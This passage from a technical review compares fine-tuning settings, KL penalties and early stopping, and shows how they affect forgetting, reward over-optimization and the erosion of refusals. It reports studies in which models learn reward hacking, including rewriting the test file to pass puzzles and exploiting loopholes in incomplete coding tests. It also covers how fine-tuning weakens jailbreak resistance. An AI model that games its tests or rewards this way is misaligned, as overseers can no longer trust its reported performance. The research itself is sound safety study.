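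The two papers differ on whether a small fixed learning rate is good enough in practice. Lin and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on MedCalc, a set of medical calculation problems based on patient notes. Lowering the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ reduced the models' average MedCalc score from 55.8 to 53.4 percent, but raised their average on general tests of math, coding and instruction following from 38.1 to 69.2 percent. Gemma 3 4B did slightly better on MedCalc at the lower rate, while Qwen2.5 3B did 5 points worse.

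These runs lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which helps training converge. The large gap in general ability is therefore hard to attribute to a failure to converge, which was a possible objection to the constant-rate experiments.

The FINCH experiments were much less favorable to small fixed rates. The models were taught university chemistry, facts about fictional authors, and instruction following in Galician, a language with little pretraining text. In the table, the first number in each pair is the new-task score and the second is the average change on four general benchmarks. For Galician, the new-task score is how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's Galician to the starting model's, adjusted for ties.

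| Model and new task | Starting score | SFT, best new-task score | SFT, small fixed rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, author facts | 53.5 | 83.5 / −9.6 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, author facts | 52.8 | 83.3 / −9.0 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 29.2 | 62.5 / −10.9 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, chemistry | 38.3 | 55.8 / −9.6 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
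| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 50.0 | 89.0 / −14.3 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Galician | 50.0 | 97.0 / −8.5 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

With the small learning rate, Qwen3-4B forgot little but gained only 12 points on author facts, compared with 30 under ordinary SFT. The shortfall was much smaller for Llama on Galician, at 3 points.

Differences in training length probably explain part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues trained on MedCalc for 20 epochs, or about 12,600 steps, and kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score. The FINCH experiments ran for at most five epochs, or 1,125 steps on the author facts, so the small-rate run may have stopped too early. The researchers had also chosen its rate as the largest that kept forgetting below 2 points, which partly guaranteed low forgetting.

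It is unclear how much more training the low-rate run would have needed. Joshi and colleagues found that a third epoch at low rates helped slightly, but the models still performed worse than those trained for two epochs at higher rates. When Lin and colleagues taught math to a coding model for two epochs, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ was too low to reach competitive math scores, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance. Neither result shows what would happen if the low-rate run continued until it caught up.

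The kind of data may matter as well. In MedCalc, the models already gave high probability to most tokens in the training answers, and only a few, such as an unfamiliar conversion factor, were hard to predict. Facts about invented people contain many more tokens that a model cannot predict. Lin and colleagues' theory implies that the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of hard tokens per example, so four times as many hard tokens would halve it. Their shopping experiment fits this. A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ was about as good as 10⁻⁶ when they trained models to output only a product label, but the lower rate was better when the answers also included reasoning.

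FINCH is stronger evidence that learning rates can change the model and not only the speed of training. With the same data and objective as ordinary SFT, it forgot far less, and in every row its new-task score was either higher or at most 0.2 points lower. But the comparison may overstate FINCH's advantage, because the researchers chose the ordinary SFT settings by new-task score alone. Choosing that way can favor settings that forget much more. On Joshi and colleagues' tool-use task, a lower rate and smaller batch scored 1 point lower on the new task but kept 9 more points of earlier ability. An intermediate fixed rate might have come close to FINCH, but the published comparison includes only the two extremes.

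### When equal loss and equal skill disagree

Rofin and colleagues compared models at equal training loss, while Lin and colleagues compared them at roughly equal skill on the new task. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions because training loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens may have little to do with the skill.

Suppose an answer has 98 easy tokens and 2 hard ones. One model gives each easy token a probability of 0.95 and each hard token 0.1. Another gives them 0.91 and 0.8. Their average losses are almost identical, at 0.096 and 0.097, but only the second is likely to get the hard tokens right. If a low-rate run produced the first model and a high-rate run the second, a comparison at equal loss would show that the low-rate model had forgotten less, but not that it had also learned less. Rofin and colleagues did not compare skill on the new task, and they say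 their results cannot show how to balance that skill against forgetting.

Comparing models at equal skill has the opposite weakness, because models with the same accuracy can have very different losses. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 both answer correctly, but their losses are 0.51 and 0.01. In a high-rate run, the loss may keep falling long after accuracy has leveled off. Some of the forgetting that appears to come from the high rate would then come from the additional training.

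Lower rates do better in both kinds of comparison when the slow run has enough steps to learn the task. The two comparisons give different results when it has too few, as may have been the case for the author facts. The slow run then reaches neither the loss nor the skill of the fast one, and it could be forgetting less mostly because it is not as far along in training.

In Joshi and colleagues' runs, loss on the new task was a poor guide to which models had forgotten catastrophically, no better than how far the weights had moved. The researchers tested abilities that included refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. If a developer tests a model's safety after training at a low learning rate and later reaches the same loss faster at a higher rate, the earlier results may not apply to the new model.

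## Whether stopping early does the same work as a penalty on divergence

In reinforcement learning, developers can penalize KL divergence from the starting model, or omit the penalty and stop training sooner. In least squares, stopping early and penalizing distance from the starting point give nearly the same result. The comparison is harder for language models because the reward is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, such as a reward model's score. Either method is useful mainly if it limits the model's movement before the model learns to earn reward from the proxy's errors, called reward hacking.

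### Where a penalized run ends

The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, π(y) is the trained model's probability, and r(y) is the reward. To find the best π, multiply each starting probability by e^(r(y)/β) and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1:

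π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every model, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by e^(r/β).

Suppose an answer has a starting probability of 1 percent and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other answer. At β = 1, its weight at the optimum is multiplied by 2.72, and its probability rises to 2.7 percent. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the probability is 99.6 percent. Once the run has converged, more steps don't change either probability. Without a penalty, the probability passes both values and keeps rising toward 100 percent, so the result depends on when the developer stops.

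Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), treat the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). This offers little protection in practice, because language models assign almost every text a nonzero probability. At β = 0.1, an answer with a starting probability of one in a billion reaches 50 percent if its reward advantage is about 2.1.

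With more than two kinds of answer, a stopped run can also end at a different mixture of answers than a penalized run. In the next example, answers B and C each earn a reward of 1 and answer A earns 0. The stopped run has no penalty, gives each answer its own adjustable score, and takes very small gradient steps.

| | Starting model | Penalized optimum, β = 0.46 | Stopped run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 90% | 50% | 50% |
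| B (reward 1) | 9% | 45% | 48% |
| C (reward 1) | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The penalized optimum keeps B and C in their original proportions, while the stopped run favors B, which the model already samples more often. The average reward is the same and the divergence almost the same, but C is more than twice as common under the penalty. This difference would matter a lot if B exploited a flaw in the reward and only C solved the task.

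### The over-optimization laws

According to Lambert, much RLHF research is about how best to use a "KL budget", the distance a model may move from its starting point. The most influential measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

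They compared two ways of optimizing. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that discourages large changes from one update to the next. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

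best-of-n: R = d(α_bon − β_bon d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α_RL − β_RL log d)

The α and β values are fitted, and β_RL is unrelated to the penalty strength β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way. That formula also can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

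To find the peak of the reinforcement learning formula, set its slope, α_RL − β_RL log d − β_RL, to zero. This gives

d* = e^(α_RL/β_RL − 1)

The gold score returns to its starting level at d = e^(α_RL/β_RL), which is e (about 2.7) times d*. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would therefore lose all its gains in gold score.

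The table uses α_RL = 1 and β_RL = 0.4, which are illustrative values and not measurements.

| Steps, relative to the best number | d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 5 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 1 | 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 2 | 8.96 | 80 | 1.10 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 12.18 | 148 | 0 | 0% |

The last column does not depend on α_RL or β_RL, because the share at x times the best number of steps is x(1 − log x). A run with half the best number of steps loses 15 percent of the gain and a run with double loses 39 percent, so a developer who is unsure should probably err toward a shorter run.

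The best number of steps varies between runs. Larger proxy reward models had a lower β_RL and about the same α_RL. In the illustration, lowering β_RL from 0.4 to 0.3 raises d* from 4.5 to 10.3, so the best run would be more than twice as long. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, but the larger one had diverged less after any given number of steps. A higher learning rate would presumably bring the peak forward, although Gao and colleagues did not report testing this.

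"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports experiments that varied the KL penalty, using a model and a proxy with 1.2 billion weights each. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, not on the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, an effect the researchers call "akin to early stopping". They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

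PPO may be one reason for caution, because it already includes an implicit penalty on distance from a recent version of the model, which slows the growth of KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues' runs without an explicit penalty were therefore still restrained, and another algorithm might give a different result. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty did.

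### Equal divergence, different models

Even in those experiments, the equivalence held only for the gold score. At the same KL divergence, penalized models had higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) infers that the penalty must have produced a different model, which could generalize differently. A safety claim about one model would therefore not necessarily hold for the other.

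Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. For example, some changes add divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar proxy score, yet its gold score peaked higher.

The choice of reference model matters too. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) replaces the fixed starting model in the penalty with a blend of the starting and current models, and reports higher reward at lower divergence. But for its own method, it measures divergence from the blend, which moves along with the model, so some of the apparent reduction in divergence may come from how it is measured.

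Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions and stopped every run early, using the win rate during training to choose when. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred these models' answers to reference answers.

| | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
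|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping alone | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Early stopping and a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Early stopping and gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 points, but it would have added little if stopping early had the same effect. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength, which gave those runs an extra chance to do well, and most of the figures come from a single run. The gap is still large enough to count against a general equivalence. Their algorithm made only one update per batch and had no restraint like PPO's, which may be why stopping worked less well here than in the earlier study.

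### Reference resets and gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. Each completed round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β), so k rounds multiply them by e^(kr/β). A single run with a penalty of β/k has the same optimum. In the earlier example, ten rounds at β = 1 would take the answer from 1 percent to 99.6 percent, as would one run at β = 0.1.

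In practice the results differed. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, again with a larger reward model as the gold standard. They compared resets at β = 0.3 with an ordinary run at β = 0.06. The two should match after five rounds. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. With the penalty tuned separately for each method, resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-weight Pythia model from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. Resets also helped two of the other three models, but made almost no difference to the last, a Qwen model that already won 82.5 percent of the time.

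A weaker penalty did not match the resets at any fixed strength. Reducing the strength from round to round, so that each round had the same optimum as the corresponding reset, helped but also fell short. The optimum of an objective is therefore not enough to predict what a finite run will produce.

The researchers attribute the difference to the gradient. At the start of each round, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. The gradient shrank only after the reward had leveled off, and the proxy then became more accurate on the model's current answers. Longer rounds generally gave better results. A developer who followed the usual advice on early stopping and ended each round when the reward leveled off would have missed the steps that made the proxy more reliable.

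Gradient regularization is meant to produce the same effect directly by penalizing the squared length of the gradient. It calculates the gradient at the current weights and again a tiny distance along it, then uses the difference to move the weights toward flatter regions, where small changes in them hardly affect the reward. The theory assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. If a proxy gives two similar answers very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, and flat regions should contain fewer such pairs. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, which covers continuous actions with random noise of a fixed size rather than choices between tokens.

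In one test, a KL penalty helped greatly when the reward was easy to fool but did not help when the reward was mostly accurate. A small language model graded answers to grade-school math problems, and the model in training learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented tags. A model with 1.5 billion weights ended at 1.9 percent true accuracy without regularization, 55.5 percent with a KL penalty and 67.8 percent with gradient regularization. When an automatic check of the answer replaced the grader, the three figures were 72.9, 72.4 and 75.7 percent.

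Without regularization, the gradient norm also grew as the reward hacking began, so a developer might use it to decide when to stop. Ackermann and colleagues caution that a proxy reward could be flat in regions where it is wrong, and there the gradient norm would be misleading.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty can also fail when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, a model can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

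Suppose a model copies the starting model except that, with probability 10/t, it gives an answer with a reward above t. This adds about 10 or more to the average reward, whatever t is. The table compares the model's divergence from the starting model in two cases, where the starting model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² (a heavy tail) or e^(−t) (a light tail).

| t | Probability of the extreme answer | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
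|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the model can gain a given amount of extra reward with almost no divergence by using rarer and more extreme answers. Those answers may be no better than average, so a cap on KL divergence wouldn't keep the model useful.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and that quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, gold scores fell instead, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed. Kwa and colleagues expect that independence usually fails in practice.

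They looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model scored unusually highly. Producing the best text from that search in 1 percent of outputs would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy-tailed error therefore seems more like a risk for future reward models than an explanation of current failures.

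Early stopping might give some protection here that a KL penalty does not. A run of 700 steps with 256 sampled answers per step produces about 180,000 answers. If the model stays near its starting point, an answer with a starting probability of one in a trillion has less than a one in five million chance of appearing during the run. Training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. The protection would weaken if less extreme errors gradually led the model toward such an answer.

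### Limits based on where the reward is reliable

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy. The same is true of early stopping. Both measure distance from the starting model, but the developer mainly cares whether the reward model can judge the answers.

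Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried to restrict training to answers the reward model can judge. They trained the reward model both to score its training answers and to predict each next token in them. They classed an answer as unfamiliar if it contained a token to which the model gave almost no probability. In comparisons between pairs of answers, the reward model agreed with a gold model 75.9 percent of the time on familiar answers but only 58.1 percent on unfamiliar ones. Guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. Unfamiliar answers became more common as ordinary training continued.

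Their method assigns the lowest possible value to unfamiliar tokens and leaves the values of familiar ones alone. With proxy reward models of three sizes, both proxy and gold rewards kept rising, while most of the other methods eventually over-optimized. It also avoided over-optimization at larger KL divergences than an ordinary penalty could. A model can evidently diverge a long way safely if it stays where the reward model has data. A strict limit on distance would have ruled out some of the best models.

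The method relies on the reward model being accurate on familiar answers. If people consistently preferred confident but wrong answers in the training data, those answers would count as familiar, and the restriction would not remove them.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) instead restricts the direction of updates. The method takes a few supervised steps on clean data, finds the main directions in which the weights moved, and limits reinforcement learning updates to those directions.

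Developers can also update the reward model as the answers change. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k equal parts, and collecting fresh human feedback before each, would add β_RL d log k to the gold score. At the illustrative peak, four parts would raise the gain from 1.79 to 4.28. The calculation assumes that the fitted numbers stay constant and that distances add up, and the researchers did not test it.

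### Reasoning training without the penalty

Much recent training for reasoning drops the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system, removed it because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can end up far from its starting point anyway. Its reward also came from a rule that checks the final answer, which is harder to exploit than a reward model. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

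Removing the penalty often has little effect on accuracy. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it changed the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 53.4 to 54.0 percent under GRPO, and from 54.1 to 53.3 percent under the paper's own method. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics chips, found that a penalty with β = 0.001 made the reward level off too soon, and that aggressive gradient clipping kept training stable without the penalty. In *APO* (2025), models that also handle images learned to reason faster without the penalty, but with it their training was more stable and they kept more of their general ability.

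*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) provides a clear counterexample, in which training easily collapsed without a penalty and a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. The formula for the optimum can't explain this effect, because with that coefficient a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e^10,000, so the penalty puts practically no restraint on the optimum. The penalty must have changed the path of training. It may have discouraged drift that earned no reward, since even tiny penalties add up when a long answer has diverged at thousands of tokens.

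Dropping the penalty can make the stopping point more important. In *AGPO* (2026), a math model solved 77.2 percent of problems on its first attempt when trained without a penalty, 76.8 percent with a penalty weight of β = 0.0005, and 76.3 percent with β = 0.001. But performance declined noticeably when unpenalized training continued for hundreds of steps. Training without a penalty may therefore be a poor choice for a long run, even if it gives the best results in a short one.

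Even an accurate check does not remove the problem entirely. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on competition math with a rule-based reward and no regularization. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0 to 87.9 percent on the easiest fifth of the questions and fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent on the hardest fifth. These changes are small, but accuracy also fell on the other three fifths, and it rose on all five over the same period when they added gradient regularization.

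### Reward hacking late in a run

The over-optimization laws describe a gradual decline, which may not predict what happens when a model finds a specific exploit. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws could stop holding once models could manipulate the proxy. In later runs, behavior looks fine for a long time and then deteriorates.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a search agent whose reward included points for searching, citing sources and following a format. By step 1,000 the training reward was about 0.50, while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Its author dates the final split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302. The author suspected the limit on answer length, but doubling it at step 1,416 did not help, and the author attributes the problem to the structure of the reward.

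The starting model also affects when hacking begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles along with the file that tested their solutions, so a model could either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test. Two of eight models learned to cheat under reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then used SFT to train the other models on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Several of these models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during training. Llama 3.1 8B still did not cheat. Smaller models began cheating earlier when a dataset of fixed size contained a higher share of cheating examples.

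A KL penalty does not solve the problem of cheating learned during SFT, because it keeps the model close to a starting model that already cheats. Suppose cheating earns 1 more reward than anything else the model can do, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. If the starting model cheats one time in a million, the model that best trades off reward against the penalty cheats 2 percent of the time. If SFT has raised the starting rate to 1 percent, that figure becomes 99.6 percent. A penalty strength or step count that was safe for the original model may therefore not be safe after SFT.

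*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tracks proxy and true performance in a coding model with 14 billion weights. The proxy was an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and a complete set measured true performance. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and later fell to 12 percent, while the pass rate on the proxy tests climbed to 86 percent. Sustained hacking, defined as at least a quarter of solutions passing the proxy tests while failing almost all of the complete tests, began only around step 164. A developer who waited for frequent hacking before stopping would have stopped more than 60 steps after the best checkpoint.

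The researchers found earlier signs of hacking by regularly showing the model a fixed set of solutions and asking whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might exploit them. The model got better at answering these questions about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Some checkpoints hacked less than 5 percent of the time but scored high on the questions, and 20 steps later the hacking rate averaged 37 percent.

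Switching to an accurate reward did not undo this. Around step 180, when the hacking rate was 40 percent, the researchers began using the complete tests to reward the model. Hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent, but the model could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. A step limit based on the first run would have been far too high for the second, even though the model looked almost free of hacking when the second run began.

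## Whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals because of its data or its settings

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* first reported this in 2023. Besides the Alpaca run described earlier, the study included one epoch of training on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. This raised the share of highly harmful answers from 0.6 to 12.1 percent in Llama 2 7B Chat and from 4.5 to 23.9 percent in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Llama run used the officially recommended learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batch size of 128, so careless settings can't fully explain the result. But settings had affected the amount of damage in the Alpaca runs, and it was still unclear how much of the damage a developer could avoid.

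### What better settings achieved

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argued that poor settings cause much of the damage. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3.2 1B on Dolly with many settings. Their ordinary run used AdamW, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16.

To measure safety, they gave each model 520 harmful requests and counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a fixed list. GPT-4o also rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. To measure usefulness, GPT-4o scored the models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction following. The table shows the results for Llama 2 on Dolly.

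| | MT-Bench score | Attack success rate (phrase list) | GPT-4o harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 4.46 | 15.96% | 1.594 |
| Best settings found | 4.89 | 4.62% | 1.338 |
| Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.70% | 1.024 |

On Alpaca, the best settings reduced the attack success rate from 18.46 to 8.08 percent, and weight averaging reduced it to 3.08 percent.

For Llama 2, the researchers tried batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256 and learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. They also tried gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches into one update and so works like a larger batch. For Llama 3.2, they tried batch sizes of 16 and 32 and learning rates as low as 2 × 10⁻⁸. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation generally made the models safer at similar MT-Bench scores.

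The effect of longer training depended on the learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate stayed high regardless of the number of epochs, but at 2 × 10⁻⁵ it fell from 15.56 to 8.56 percent with more epochs. This is some evidence against the view that a lower learning rate only delays the damage, although ten epochs may be too few to tell.

Better settings also helped two other models, reducing the attack success rate from 63.46 to 13.27 percent in Qwen2.5 3B and from 49.04 to 18.27 percent in Phi-3. These settings helped much less against jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Llama 2 still answered 48.85 percent of jailbreaks unsafely, compared with 57.50 percent under ordinary settings. Its score on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks fell from 80.48 to 74.76.

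The improvement looks larger because the baseline used a batch size of 16, an eighth of the recommended size. In the 2023 run at the recommended size, 12.1 percent of answers were still highly harmful, though on a different test.

### Fewer steps or gentler steps

The larger batches also meant fewer steps per epoch. This version of Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so one epoch takes 900 steps at a batch size of 16 but only about 56 at 256. Kim and colleagues trained the slower runs for more epochs to compensate. At a batch size of 64, five epochs take more steps than one epoch of the ordinary run, but at 256 they take only about 280.

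The accumulation runs on Llama 3.2 come closer to a fair comparison. They appear to pair accumulation over 1, 5, 10 and 20 batches with 1, 5, 10 and 20 epochs, which would give every run 900 steps. However, the schedule multiplied the learning rate by 0.85 at intervals. If this happened after each epoch, the runs with more epochs took most of their steps at lower learning rates.

| Batches per update | Epochs | Steps | Sum of learning rates, in multiples of the initial rate |
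|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 5 | 5 | 900 | 668 |
| 10 | 10 | 900 | 482 |
| 20 | 20 | 900 | 288 |

The limit on how far the weights can move would then be less than a third as large in the last run as in the first, even though the extra epochs equalize the number of steps. The runs probably show that smaller total movement protects refusals, but they can't show that larger batches do so by themselves.

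MT-Bench is also a poor check on whether the gentler runs learned as much, because Llama 2 7B Chat could already follow instructions before it was trained on Dolly. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an MT-Bench score of 5.40 for this model before fine-tuning and 3.36 after training on all of Dolly. Scores from the two studies may not be directly comparable, but a run that learned nothing would probably have scored well on both usefulness and safety. The loss on held-out Dolly examples would have been a better test of learning.

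### What the phrase list counts as safe

An answer counts as safe if it contains a phrase from a list that includes "illegal", "As an" and "Hello!". An answer that warns that something is illegal and then explains how to do it would therefore count as safe, while an incoherent answer with none of the phrases would count as unsafe. GPT-4o's ratings put the three Dolly runs in the same order, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from the phrase list, though its size is less certain.

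The best settings and weight averaging also differ by only 10 answers out of 520 requests, 24 (4.62 percent) against 14 (2.70 percent).

### Averaging the weights

An exponential moving average blends each new set of weights into a running average. With θ_t for the weights after step t, and m for the share of the old average that each update keeps, the formula in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* is:

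average_t = m × average_(t−1) + (1 − m) × θ_t

The average begins at the starting model's weights, which make up m^t of it after t steps. With m = 0.999, they would still make up 41 percent of the average after 900 steps. The averaged model would therefore change much less than the trained one, which is the intuition behind the method.

But the experiments used values of m between 0.01 and 0.4, and the 2.70 percent result came from m = 0.25. At that value, the starting weights make up less than a thousandth of the average after five steps, so the averaged model is almost identical to the latest one. If training instead continued from the average, each step would shrink by only a quarter. Neither version seems strong enough to reduce the attack success rate from 15.96 to 2.70 percent.

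A different update would keep the model close to its starting point. If the program blended in the original weights themselves after every step, with a share of m, repeated steps in one direction could never take the model farther than (1 − m)/m steps from the start, which is three steps at m = 0.25. Kim and colleagues describe their method as using momentum updates with the original model's parameters, a description that fits this update better than it fits their formula. The result is promising, but another team would need to know which update the code performs before relying on it.

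An explicit penalty on large weight changes reduced the attack success rate only to 14.42 percent on Dolly and made no difference on Alpaca. A stronger penalty might have worked better, but these results give little support to the view that good settings simply have the same effect as such a penalty. LoRA did much better, with 3.72 percent on Dolly, and gradient clipping gave 9.62 percent.

### The safety basin

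Kim and colleagues explain their results with the idea of a "safety basin", a region around a chat model's weights in which it keeps refusing harmful requests. Peng, Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They moved the weights of four chat models in random directions, scaling the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. At each distance, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and checked its responses for refusal phrases. Refusals held steady under small changes, then collapsed abruptly as the changes grew, while the models' general abilities declined gradually from the start. Larger models had wider basins.

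On this account, a high learning rate or a small batch moves the model's weights out of the basin, and gentler settings keep them inside. Kim and colleagues found that attack success rose with the distance between the starting and fine-tuned weights. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared once the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.004, while usefulness fell slowly.

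However, random noise is a misleading guide to how far training can safely go. By the square-root estimate used earlier, 900 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would move a typical weight by about 0.0006, far less than 0.004. But the short harmful run described earlier removed most refusals while moving each weight by at most about 0.00012. The basin must therefore be much narrower in the directions training takes than in random ones.

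*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a lower limit on a model's safety score from the distance that fine-tuning moves its weights. Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 under Gaussian noise in its weights with a standard deviation of 0.003. Under the standard bound for such noise, a guaranteed score of 0.9 falls to about 0.61 once all the weights together have moved a distance of 0.003. A single Adam step at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ can move 7 billion weights a combined distance of about 1.7, so this kind of guarantee is of no practical use for an ordinary run.

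In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured its movement in a "danger direction", the direction in which the weights had moved when they trained the model on harmful answers. At first the model moved quickly in this direction, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. This looks like a model leaving a basin, and stopping early would have preserved much of its safety. But a developer who tested the model near the end of the first phase could have approved a run length only slightly shorter than a dangerous one.

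### Harmless datasets that do different amounts of damage

Different harmless datasets do different amounts of damage at the same settings, so settings are not the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on ORCA, a collection of answers with detailed explanations. They used 15,000 examples to match Dolly and 50,000 to match Alpaca, so each run took about as many steps as the one it was matched to. The attack success rate was 0 percent with the smaller set and 0.19 percent, or one answer in 520, with the larger one.

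The researchers could not fully explain this. ORCA resembled a safety dataset only very slightly more than Dolly or Alpaca did. The phrase list may also have made the result look better than it was, since longer answers have more chances to include a listed phrase, but a fall from about 16 percent to zero is probably too large for that to be the only reason.

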